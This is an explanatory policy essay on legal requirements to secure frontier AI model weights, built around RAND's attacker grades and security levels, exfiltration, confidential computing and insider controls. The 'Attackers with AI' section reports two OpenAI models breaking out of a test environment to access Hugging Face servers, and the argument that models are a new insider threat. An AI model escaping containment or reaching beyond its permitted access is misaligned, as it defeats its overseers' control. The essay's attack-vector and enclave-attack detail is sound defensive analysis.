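# Legal Requirements to Secure Frontier AI Model Weights and the Infrastructure That Holds Them

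## Model weights, where they are kept, and why a law would protect them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts each number slightly until the model predicts that data well. The finished weights govern how the model interprets its input and produces its output, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* explains. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

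Legislators have begun to treat the security of model weights as a matter of public interest. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give those models an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Several US states require developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to publish a plan that covers the security of the weights, and bills in the US Congress propose similar requirements. Legislators worry mainly about exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the systems that hold it. They also worry about tampering, because an intruder who can alter weights could plant hidden behaviour in a model that millions of people use.

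### Where the copies are

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND put the size of frontier models at terabytes and expected it to grow. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but moving it across a network takes time and produces traffic that a defender can notice. RAND contrasts this with a model's architecture, the structure that developers fix before training starts, which is compact enough for an engineer to memorise and take elsewhere.

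A single model exists in many copies. During training, the weights are held in the working memory of thousands of chips in a data centre, and the software periodically saves a snapshot (a "checkpoint") so that a hardware fault does not wipe out the whole run. A late checkpoint is nearly as valuable to a thief as the final version. Researchers then load copies onto other machines to test the model, refine its behaviour or compress it. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting weights from states, said that some copies were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to move them back into data centres.

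Serving customers requires still more copies of the weights. Customers send text to a server and get text back without receiving the weights themselves, but every server that answers them must hold the weights in memory, so each new platform usually means copies in more buildings. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, listed its main models as available through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Versions for US national security work ran in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Older models were still sold through the same commercial services, and some models were never released outside the company.

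This spread matters for any law because the developer does not own most of these buildings. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique of the company's voluntary safety policy, assumes that weights are at most as secure as the computing firms that host them. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of that report, the company has since made a similar concession, that its exposure grows as it takes on computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity.

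RAND chose to focus on model weights because protecting them is feasible. Many people may need to use the model, but few need to read the full file, so a developer can put a narrow interface between users and the weights. The developer cannot simply keep the weights offline, however, because customers expect the model to be available at all hours.

### What a thief gains, and what a thief still needs

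Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. In 2024, RAND cited estimates that the computing used for training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a model was far cheaper, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the computing cost of training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief also benefits from the data and research that went into training, which a rival would otherwise have to assemble separately.

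A thief who steals the weights also escapes the developer's control. Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, logs, and bans on abusive accounts, run on the developer's own servers and are not part of the stolen file. In 2026, Anthropic had two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with identical weights, according to ai.rud.is. Fable 5 had broader filters and went on general sale, while the company limited Mythos 5 to invited users after tests showed a leap in its ability to attack computer systems. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have had the restricted model too. Other safeguards are trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, but Thiergart points out that a thief can remove those by training the model further.

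Once model weights are stolen, nobody can recall the copy. By 2024 RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. By contrast, in an April 2026 incident described by ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use several Anthropic models, including an early version of Mythos, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and cancelling the key was enough because the contractors had never held the weights.

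According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which an expert might infer from the structure of the weights. Running the model also requires electricity and engineers who can operate a cluster. Holding the weights of a two-terabyte model takes eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and serving a large population of users takes many thousands. A small criminal group could thus run a stolen model on a modest scale, perhaps enough to plan an attack or write malicious software. A state with its own data centres could use it across an intelligence service or an economy. The consequences of a theft therefore depend on who commits it, which is why the attacker's identity matters so much in the design of these rules.

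### Imitation and stolen methods

News reports often speak of "stealing" a model when nobody has accessed its weights. The usual technique is distillation, in which a company sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The agencies attributed the campaigns to six firms and named Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

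Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to a distillation campaign by one Chinese developer, MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A distiller obtains training material but must still pay to train its own model, which may fall short of the original. The defences against distillation are also different. Developers check who their customers are, look for suspicious patterns of use and shorten the reasoning that the model displays, none of which involves securing a server. RAND counts mimicry among the threats to weights, but a statute worded around unauthorised access to the weights would not cover it, because the distiller uses only the access offered to customers. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, Anthropic argued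 in August 2026 that each step that makes imitation harder also makes outright theft more attractive by comparison.

Research methods are another target for theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

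Methods are much harder to guard than weights. They are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can reveal one in conversation at a party. A law that covers only weights leaves most methods unprotected. It does protect some indirectly because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, a person with access to the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

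### Why the market might not be enough

Companies protect valuable things even when no law requires it, so a legal duty to do so needs a justification. RAND distinguishes a developer's commercial motive for security, which is to keep what it paid for, from the public motive, which arises only if a stolen model could seriously harm people who have no stake in the company.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that a developer's own interest in protecting its weights will not lead it to protect them as well as the public needs. This is partly because a developer weighs the cost of a security measure against its own expected loss, which is only a fraction of the total harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. If a theft would cost the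 company $3 billion, the measure saves it $60 million a year on average, and the company sensibly declines. If the same theft would also do $10 billion of damage to everyone else, the measure saves society as a whole $260 million a year on average, so declining it is a bad decision for the world. Nevo's own example is tampering, in which a foreign state plants a hidden flaw for use in wartime that does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

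The other part is competition. Strong security costs money and slows work down, so a developer that adopts it alone loses ground to rivals that do not. Thiergart, who wants much stronger protection, concedes that the strict compartments of secret government programmes would impose prohibitive costs on AI research. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), a report from the Israeli news site ynet, likewise says that tighter security could cost the companies dearly. A rule that binds every competitor removes this disadvantage, but a developer in a country without such a rule keeps its advantage.

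This reasoning shows that companies will buy less security than the public needs, but not that a legal duty is the best way to close the gap. Nevo mainly proposes that the US government develop the missing technology and build secure prototype facilities, and leaves open whether companies should later adopt the results voluntarily, in return for incentives, or because they are required to. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or relief from building regulations to companies that reach a high level of security.

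The counterargument is that AI companies already have an unusually strong reason to protect their weights. A company that sells access to a closed model has little to sell once the weights have been leaked or stolen, and Nevo grants that this incentive is strong. There is evidence that companies act on it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced tighter security for a new model as a precaution under the company's own policy, although no statute required it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its measures included limits on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and a ban on unapproved software on staff devices.

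That incentive has not yet led the leading companies to secure themselves against highly capable state attackers. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels of protection. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes the story, reports that the third level keeps out criminal syndicates but cannot reliably stop hackers who work for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact grade, but Anthropic itself had said in August that its protections were not designed to stop highly capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

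That is roughly the pattern Nevo's argument predicts. Companies have paid for protection against the criminals and corporate spies who would hurt their business, but not against foreign intelligence services, whose theft of the weights might lose them few customers while doing great harm to other people. The evidence is not conclusive, though. Defences against the most capable states may be missing because nobody yet knows how to provide them at a data centre that also has to serve customers. Nevo thinks they are years away even with a national effort, and Thiergart thinks they are impossible without government help. To the extent that this is the obstacle, a statute cannot produce the defences, and money for research would do more. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, however, told the Financial Times, in Faisal's account, that the companies could do much more now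 and that someone should require them to.

Another weakness of voluntary protection is that the company can rewrite its promise. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy listed specific controls that the company had to have in place. By February 2026 Anthropic had dropped the requirement for fixed lists, which it had found too rigid. That may well have been good engineering judgement, but anyone outside the company who had relied on the old list had no say in the change.

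### What a duty has to specify

Any law that replaces such promises must define who and what it covers, set a standard of protection, and require proof that the standard is met. Coverage is hard to define because copies of the weights are scattered. A rule addressed only to developers leaves out the cloud companies that hold weights for them, and a rule about released models leaves out checkpoints and models kept in-house. Setting a standard means deciding, openly or by default, which attackers the developer must be able to stop. The dispute over the RAND assessments shows why proof is needed, since outsiders could not see inside the company and the company could dismiss their findings for that reason.

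Finally, the law needs a penalty. To change what developers spend on security before a theft, legislators have to penalise poor protection, or false statements about it, whether or not anyone has stolen anything. A fine imposed only after a theft is discovered would rarely be effective, because a competent spy service may leave no trace and the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

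## Measuring adequacy by the attacker: the RAND security levels

Whether security is adequate depends on who is attacking. Good passwords and up-to-date software will keep a hobbyist out of a server, but they do little against an intelligence service that has recruited one of the administrators. A statute that requires "adequate" protection without naming an attacker leaves each developer to pick one, so two companies with very different defences can both say they comply. RAND noted in 2024 that general cybersecurity frameworks had been moving towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thought this reasonable where a company mostly risks its own money, but saw a problem where the rest of society depends on the company's security.

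RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* proposes a common scale. It sorts attackers into five grades and defines five security levels, each by the grade of attacker it should stop. Developers, their critics and the press now debate weight security largely in these terms. RAND leaves others to decide how much security a model needs, so a legislator who uses the scale still has to choose a level.

### Five grades of attacker

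RAND calls the grades operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each describes roughly the largest operation that belongs in it.

| Grade | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No tools in place, no access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
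| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or an insider with fewer resources but legitimate access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus a state's legal cover and power to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies |
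| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top few priorities of the most capable states |

The grades apply to operations, so one attacker can appear in several rows. A skilled criminal group's widespread, untargeted attacks count as OC2. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Whether a developer faces an OC4 or OC5 operation depends on how badly a foreign government wants its model, which can change even if the developer does nothing.

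The budgets also understate what states can do. A state that has already developed a way into common software can reuse it, so attacking one more target costs it far less than it would cost a newcomer.

OC3 is unusual in grouping crime syndicates with employees. RAND groups them because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

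RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. Four cover familiar hacking: exploiting software flaws, stealing or guessing login details, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy on a less protected machine. A fifth is specific to AI and includes tampering with the machine-learning software that developers download. The other four are eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

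RAND listed an attack method if it found evidence of the method's use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. Some of the methods are cheap, such as a USB cable that cost $180 and gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

For each vector, the experts estimated how likely a single operation of each grade was to succeed. RAND recorded the answers as scores from 1 to 5, each standing for a band of probability. A selection, with the scores turned back into percentages, looks like this:

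| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using one unknown software flaw | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Drawing on a large stock of such flaws | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
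| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

Only ten of the 38 attack vectors give an amateur a better than one-in-five chance of success, while twenty give a top-priority state operation a better than four-in-five chance. RAND gives nine vectors the lowest score for every attacker grade up to OC3 and a higher score for states, although it reports eight in its text. These include planting an agent and defeating physical hardware protection. A company that prepares only for criminals has little reason to defend against any of them.

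These percentages give the chance that one step succeeds against a hypothetical average technology company with only basic security, not the chance that someone steals a frontier model. They also describe a single attempt. If a method works 30 per cent of the time and five groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

### Five levels of security

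RAND defines each security level by the attackers a system at that level should be able to stop. A system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" attackers of the matching grade, though RAND adds the qualifier "most" at SL2 and SL4. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states.

RAND gave each level a benchmark, which lists the measures it estimated to be the minimum needed to reach that level. It first assigned each measure against a given attack vector to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on that vector, then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

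SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern commercial products properly. Staff log in with a second factor as well as a password, the company limits and logs access to sensitive files, and it installs software updates reasonably often. RAND considered this enough to stop only the most trivial attackers.

SL2 applies established good practice throughout the company. The company keeps the weights on servers rather than laptops, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system, and tracks every copy of the weights on its network. Guards control entry to the data centre. Outside experts test the defences, and the company runs a bug bounty programme. The SL2 benchmark does not cover insider threats, which RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

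At SL3 the developer must assume that the attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee. Authorised staff can therefore use the weights only through a narrow software interface built to make copying hard, and more than one person must approve sensitive actions. The developer runs a programme to detect insider threats, hires an elite outside team to attack it with knowledge of its designs, and sets traps for intruders. An attacker should have to defeat two independent layers of security.

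At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, so specialised hardware has to enforce the main protections, including a cap on how fast data can leave. The benchmark includes four independent layers of protection and adds confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted even while processing it, so that not even the machine's operator can read it. The company also occasionally tests the integrity of its employees, vets its investors, and lets its security team overrule colleagues. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity much more than the lower levels.

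SL5 has eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for serving users. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In May 2025, Thiergart's task force aimed to make SL5 available to US developers within three years.

### How far to trust the levels

RAND built the scale from published literature and interviews with 32 experts. Six were government national security staff, six came from the security industry, and fourteen were senior employees of frontier AI companies. The company employees know these systems best, but their employers would have to pay for any level that became law. The experts gave estimates and commented on the provisional results, and some debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. Because some answered in words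 or ranges, RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and wanted modest changes to SL3, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that only the low tens of people could safely have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

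The security levels are organised expert judgement, and a law that adopts them should treat them that way. RAND did not build systems to each benchmark, attack them and count the thefts. The definitions use the word "likely" without giving a probability, and the scale does not show how much moving from SL2 to SL3 reduces the yearly risk of theft.

Completing a benchmark also doesn't guarantee the result that defines the level. A company might install every listed measure and still lose the weights because someone left an extra copy on a poorly protected machine. Another might stop the attackers specified for that level by different means. RAND said the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Anyone who writes "SL3" into a contract or statute therefore has to say whether it means stopping crime syndicates and insiders or installing the listed measures.

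RAND thought that if the estimates are wrong, they might well be too optimistic about defence. Advanced intruders often stay hidden for years, and several national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they know about never become public. The analysis also mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret. Defence is harder for a developer whose own government is willing to break into domestic companies.

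RAND's follow-up on research methods, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, added a numerical check. Twenty experts rated how feasible each attack was and how well the defences would work, and the researchers compared the two ratings to find levels that looked too weak or too strong. This makes the judgements more consistent with each other, but both ratings are still opinions. The follow-up reprinted the 2024 attacker grades, including their budgets and team sizes, unchanged.

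### What thieves and leakers have taken so far

Real incidents offer a partial check on this, though few involve weights. The clearest cases are still the Meta and Mistral leaks, which the press reported in March 2023 and January 2024.

Several of the other cases involve employees. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). Prosecutors said that Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure (SecureWorld, *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China*, 2026). The Justice Department called it the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China (The Washington Times, 2026).

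Two cases at OpenAI became public in October 2026, and both rest on allegations. Prosecutors charged an engineer over a recording device OpenAI found behind a television in an executive conference room. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the engineer has entered no known plea, that nobody alleges a foreign government was involved, and that OpenAI says it lost no weights, source code or customer data. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI accuses a former employee of sending more than 100 files about an unreleased consumer device to personal accounts and pitching the device to Apple.

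Most of the other incidents involved outsiders or mistakes. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of models that companies use internally, cites a 2023 case in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. It also lists two accidents at Anthropic in March 2026. A misconfigured publishing system revealed the Mythos Preview model early, and the company exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. The contractors' unauthorised use of Mythos followed in April. Neither that incident nor the distillation campaigns involved copying weights.

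Ding had legitimate access to Google's systems, a situation that the SL2 benchmark leaves out and SL3 is meant to cover. A duty set at SL2 would therefore miss the kind of offender that prosecutors have caught. Known cases are a poor guide to the top of the scale, however. They include no confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state, but that would be so whether no state had tried or one had succeeded in secret. Legislators who worked only from known cases would stop at SL3, whatever the true risk from states.

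### Where developers stand now

In an early public estimate in May 2025, based on personal dealings with the companies, Thiergart said that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few may have begun on SL4, and some were much lower. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3. It credited Anthropic with at least one SL4 measure, a rule that staff machines run only approved software. Anthropic also capped the rate of outgoing data, but at the network level, whereas SL4 calls for a hardware limit. In the security reviews reported in December 2026, security was at or just below SL3.

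The three estimates are consistent with slow progress from SL2 to about SL3, but none is a full audit. The first is one person's impression, the second draws largely on what companies publish, and Anthropic disputes the third. They also provide little information about developers outside the leading few.

Companies' published plans have promised much less security than the companies were already building. Nevo pointed out in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. SL2, by definition, is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. By Nevo's account, OpenAI's policy at the time committed it to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

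### Attackers with AI

RAND grades attackers by their people, expertise, time and money. AI changes how much of each an operation needs. If a model can do the work of several experienced hackers, one person with $10,000 can attempt what used to take a team of ten with $1 million, and an OC2 attacker becomes an OC3 threat.

Models have improved at this work very quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says that in 2023 models could do apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. In 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. That undermines some of the benchmarks'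 wording. RAND asks for "moderately frequent" software updates at SL1 and "very frequent" ones at SL3, but a monthly update that looked prompt when attackers needed most of a year now gives them a long time to exploit a flaw.

The number of known flaws has jumped too. By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. It also finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. Since the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled as well, to about 1,400.

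Attackers also do not need an account with a leading developer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones at such work by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On that estimate, hacking ability that appears in a closed model, behind its developer's filters and monitoring, is available about half a year later to anyone with the computers to run an open model.

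AI helps attackers most with software, where RAND's experts saw a steep difference between grades of attacker and regarded a large stock of unknown flaws as mainly an advantage of states. It doesn't give a criminal group legal cover, the power to tap telephone networks or agents in place for decades. The gap between OC3 and OC4 is therefore narrowing much more for software attacks than for other routes. Since RAND sorted its measures by what each grade could do in 2024, some SL4 measures may already be necessary against criminals. Unlike a duty to install the 2024 list for SL3, a duty to stop criminals would automatically adjust to that change.

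The scale also has no category for an AI system that attacks without instructions from a thief. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets (Law360, *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*). Thiergart had argued a year earlier that developers should treat their own models as a new type of insider threat. Such a model would have an employee's access and be better at finding flaws than all but a few employees. Under RAND's definition of OC3, insiders are assumed to have much less expertise than the outside professionals in the same category.

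Defenders use the same tools. OpenAI says that it used its own models to analyse the hidden recording device and identify who had planted it. Leading developers also have their newest models before anyone else and can use them to find and repair flaws in their own code first. Nevo nevertheless expects attackers to benefit sooner, because they can use a new tool at once, whereas defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate its introduction on critical systems. That argument is persuasive for software in general, because finding flaws is now much faster but installing the repairs still depends on thousands of separate organisations. A store of weights is more favourable to defenders, because one company controls it and can limit the software that touches it, which leaves less code for an attacker's model to search for flaws.

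## Protecting the weights: access, encryption and limits on outgoing data

A developer can limit the software that touches its weights only if it knows where every copy is, including those that researchers make for their own work. At SL2, RAND allows such copies if the company either blocks badly protected ones or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make copies on their own. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy of the weights, such as one for a new data centre.

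Keeping track of copies of the weights removes the easiest targets and makes the other controls possible, because an organization cannot protect copies it has forgotten. However, tracking cannot reduce the number of copies much while customers are using the model.

Encryption protects those copies while they are stored on a disk or sent between buildings. It scrambles the file with a secret key, so someone who steals the disk or taps the cable gets nothing usable. RAND calls for a strength of at least 128 bits at SL1 and 256 bits at SL2. But an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights into its memory to run the model, and it keeps them there for as long as the model is in service. An intruder who controls that server can read them, however long the key is. A statute that only required developers to encrypt stored weights would therefore do little to protect the weights on those servers.

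### Encryption while the model runs

Confidential computing, which RAND includes at SL4, is meant to close that gap. The chip runs computations inside a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The main processor keeps the customer's software in encrypted memory, using keys that the host's software never holds. The AI chips start up in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts traffic between the AI chips and the main processor and among the AI chips themselves.

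Someone can check all this remotely through attestation, in which the hardware issues a signed report on its state and the software it has loaded. The AI chip releases its session keys only after that check succeeds. A developer can also send the weights' decryption key only to machines that pass.

The main attraction is that a cloud company could then host a model without being able to read it. Anthropic's policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* interprets this to include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds offer Anthropic's models. In 2025 Anthropic required hosting partners to adopt controls equivalent to its own, including protections against insiders, but it still relies on each partner to apply them.

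Nvidia's previous generation of AI chip, the H100, encrypted neither the chip's memory nor the direct links between chips, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The next generation encrypts both, but in September 2025 no cloud provider yet offered it in confidential mode.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though they disagreed about much else at the higher levels. RAND's conditions were that the chip must generate the key to the weights inside the protected area, never let the key out, and run only audited, signed code that can output nothing except the model's answers. Without the restriction on code, the hardware would also protect a program that copies out the weights. RAND also asked for protection against physical attacks, which AI chips did not offer in 2024.

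Physical attacks remain the weak point. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the secure areas of Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker needs physical access to the machine to attach a device that reads traffic to and from memory. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must also control the operating system, and the attack takes three minutes.

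The researchers extracted keys that processors use to sign their attestation reports. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. A developer could then send the decryption key for its weights to a machine that the attacker can read. The attack also undermines Nvidia's confidential mode, because that mode depends on the main processor.

A remote hacker cannot do this alone. A technician at the cloud company could, and so could a government with power over the building, although confidential computing is supposed to shut out people like these. For now, it is a substantial obstacle to remote intruders, but against anyone who can open the server, it is no stronger than the physical security around the machine.

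### Narrow interfaces

RAND's SL3 benchmark offers three replacements for direct access to the weights, and the EU's Code of Practice also lists hardened interfaces among its controls.

One replacement is a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed. Customers can send text and get text back. Trusted researchers can also send corrections through the model to train it further, without seeing the weights. However, even a function that looks harmless can leak all the weights. For example, if a function returns one weight per request, a program could copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times.

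Another option is to let researchers run any code they like in a closed environment that restricts how much data leaves it. RAND suggests a total of less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. It also gives the example of a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, but only 20 months with all 50, so the number of accounts matters as much as the quota. Fifty full quotas also add up to 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 per cent of that model and far above the 1 per cent RAND suggests.

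The most flexible replacement is a room with an isolated network. Engineers can do anything with the weights there because no electronic device may enter or leave, but the room is expensive and hard to expand.

These restrictions would change how people work. RAND notes that many existing practices fit none of the three, including popular debugging software and much interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. Some of that research is meant to make models safer, so a law that imposed narrow interfaces immediately could delay safety work until developers had built the rooms and tools it requires.

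### People with legitimate access

Even with narrow interfaces, some employees still have substantial access to the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code under an output limit, 50 to work on the isolated network and 20 to copy the weights. The next step is to ensure that none of them can act alone.

In May 2025, Anthropic described its system for controlling access to model weights. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires after a limited time. This stops a thief with one stolen login and makes theft much harder for a malicious employee acting alone. It fails if two people collude, if the second person approves requests without reading them, or if people can bypass the system. RAND warns about systems that let an engineer force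 a change through without review, and about files that people can open directly instead of through the approved tool.

RAND applies the same rule to the software that guards the weights, because anyone who can rewrite it can give themselves access. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Under some rules, however, the model also counts as a possible insider.

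Vetting is meant to keep untrustworthy people out of these roles. At SL3 the company runs background checks on every employee and screens those with access to the weights again every six months. It also trains staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that colleagues had noticed something concerning before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but it also suggests that in most cases there were no warning signs or nobody noticed them.

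SL4 calls for a programme to screen people with direct access, comparable to the one the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. Screening is still a weak defence against states, because a person with a clean record can come under pressure later, for instance through relatives abroad. RAND concedes that nobody knows how well integrity tests predict behaviour, although some do deter misconduct.

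Companies also define insiders differently. In its 2025 standard, Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, whom it defined as people without access to the systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it and are therefore best placed to steal the model. Requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim that it was enough. A law that requires protection against "insider threats" without defining them would allow the same exclusion.

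### Monitoring and trial break-ins

Monitoring is meant to catch what the other controls miss. The company records every access to the weights and uses software to flag anything unusual, such as a jump in outgoing traffic or a connection that stays open too long. At SL4, it sends the records over a one-way link to a separate network so that an intruder cannot erase them. It can also set decoys, such as RAND's example of a fake copy of the weights that sits on a badly protected server and that no employee has reason to open. Many of RAND's experts, however, thought decoys were ineffective.

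Servers that run AI models are easier to monitor than most because they do only one job. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes their traffic predictable, but that the computing needed varies so much between queries that a theft could hide in the variation. An alarm is useful only if staff respond to it in time. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5 per cent that RAND suggests for SL3.

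If monitoring fails, a developer may still be able to trace a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues hid a short code in one layer of a model, with enough space to record when and where the copy was in use. The code survived a round of further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

Outside testers look for security holes that the company's own staff have missed. At SL3 they get an employee's login as well as the designs and code, so they can test what a dishonest employee could do. SL4 adds software that runs alongside the weights and repeatedly tries to contact the internet, to check that the weights are still isolated.

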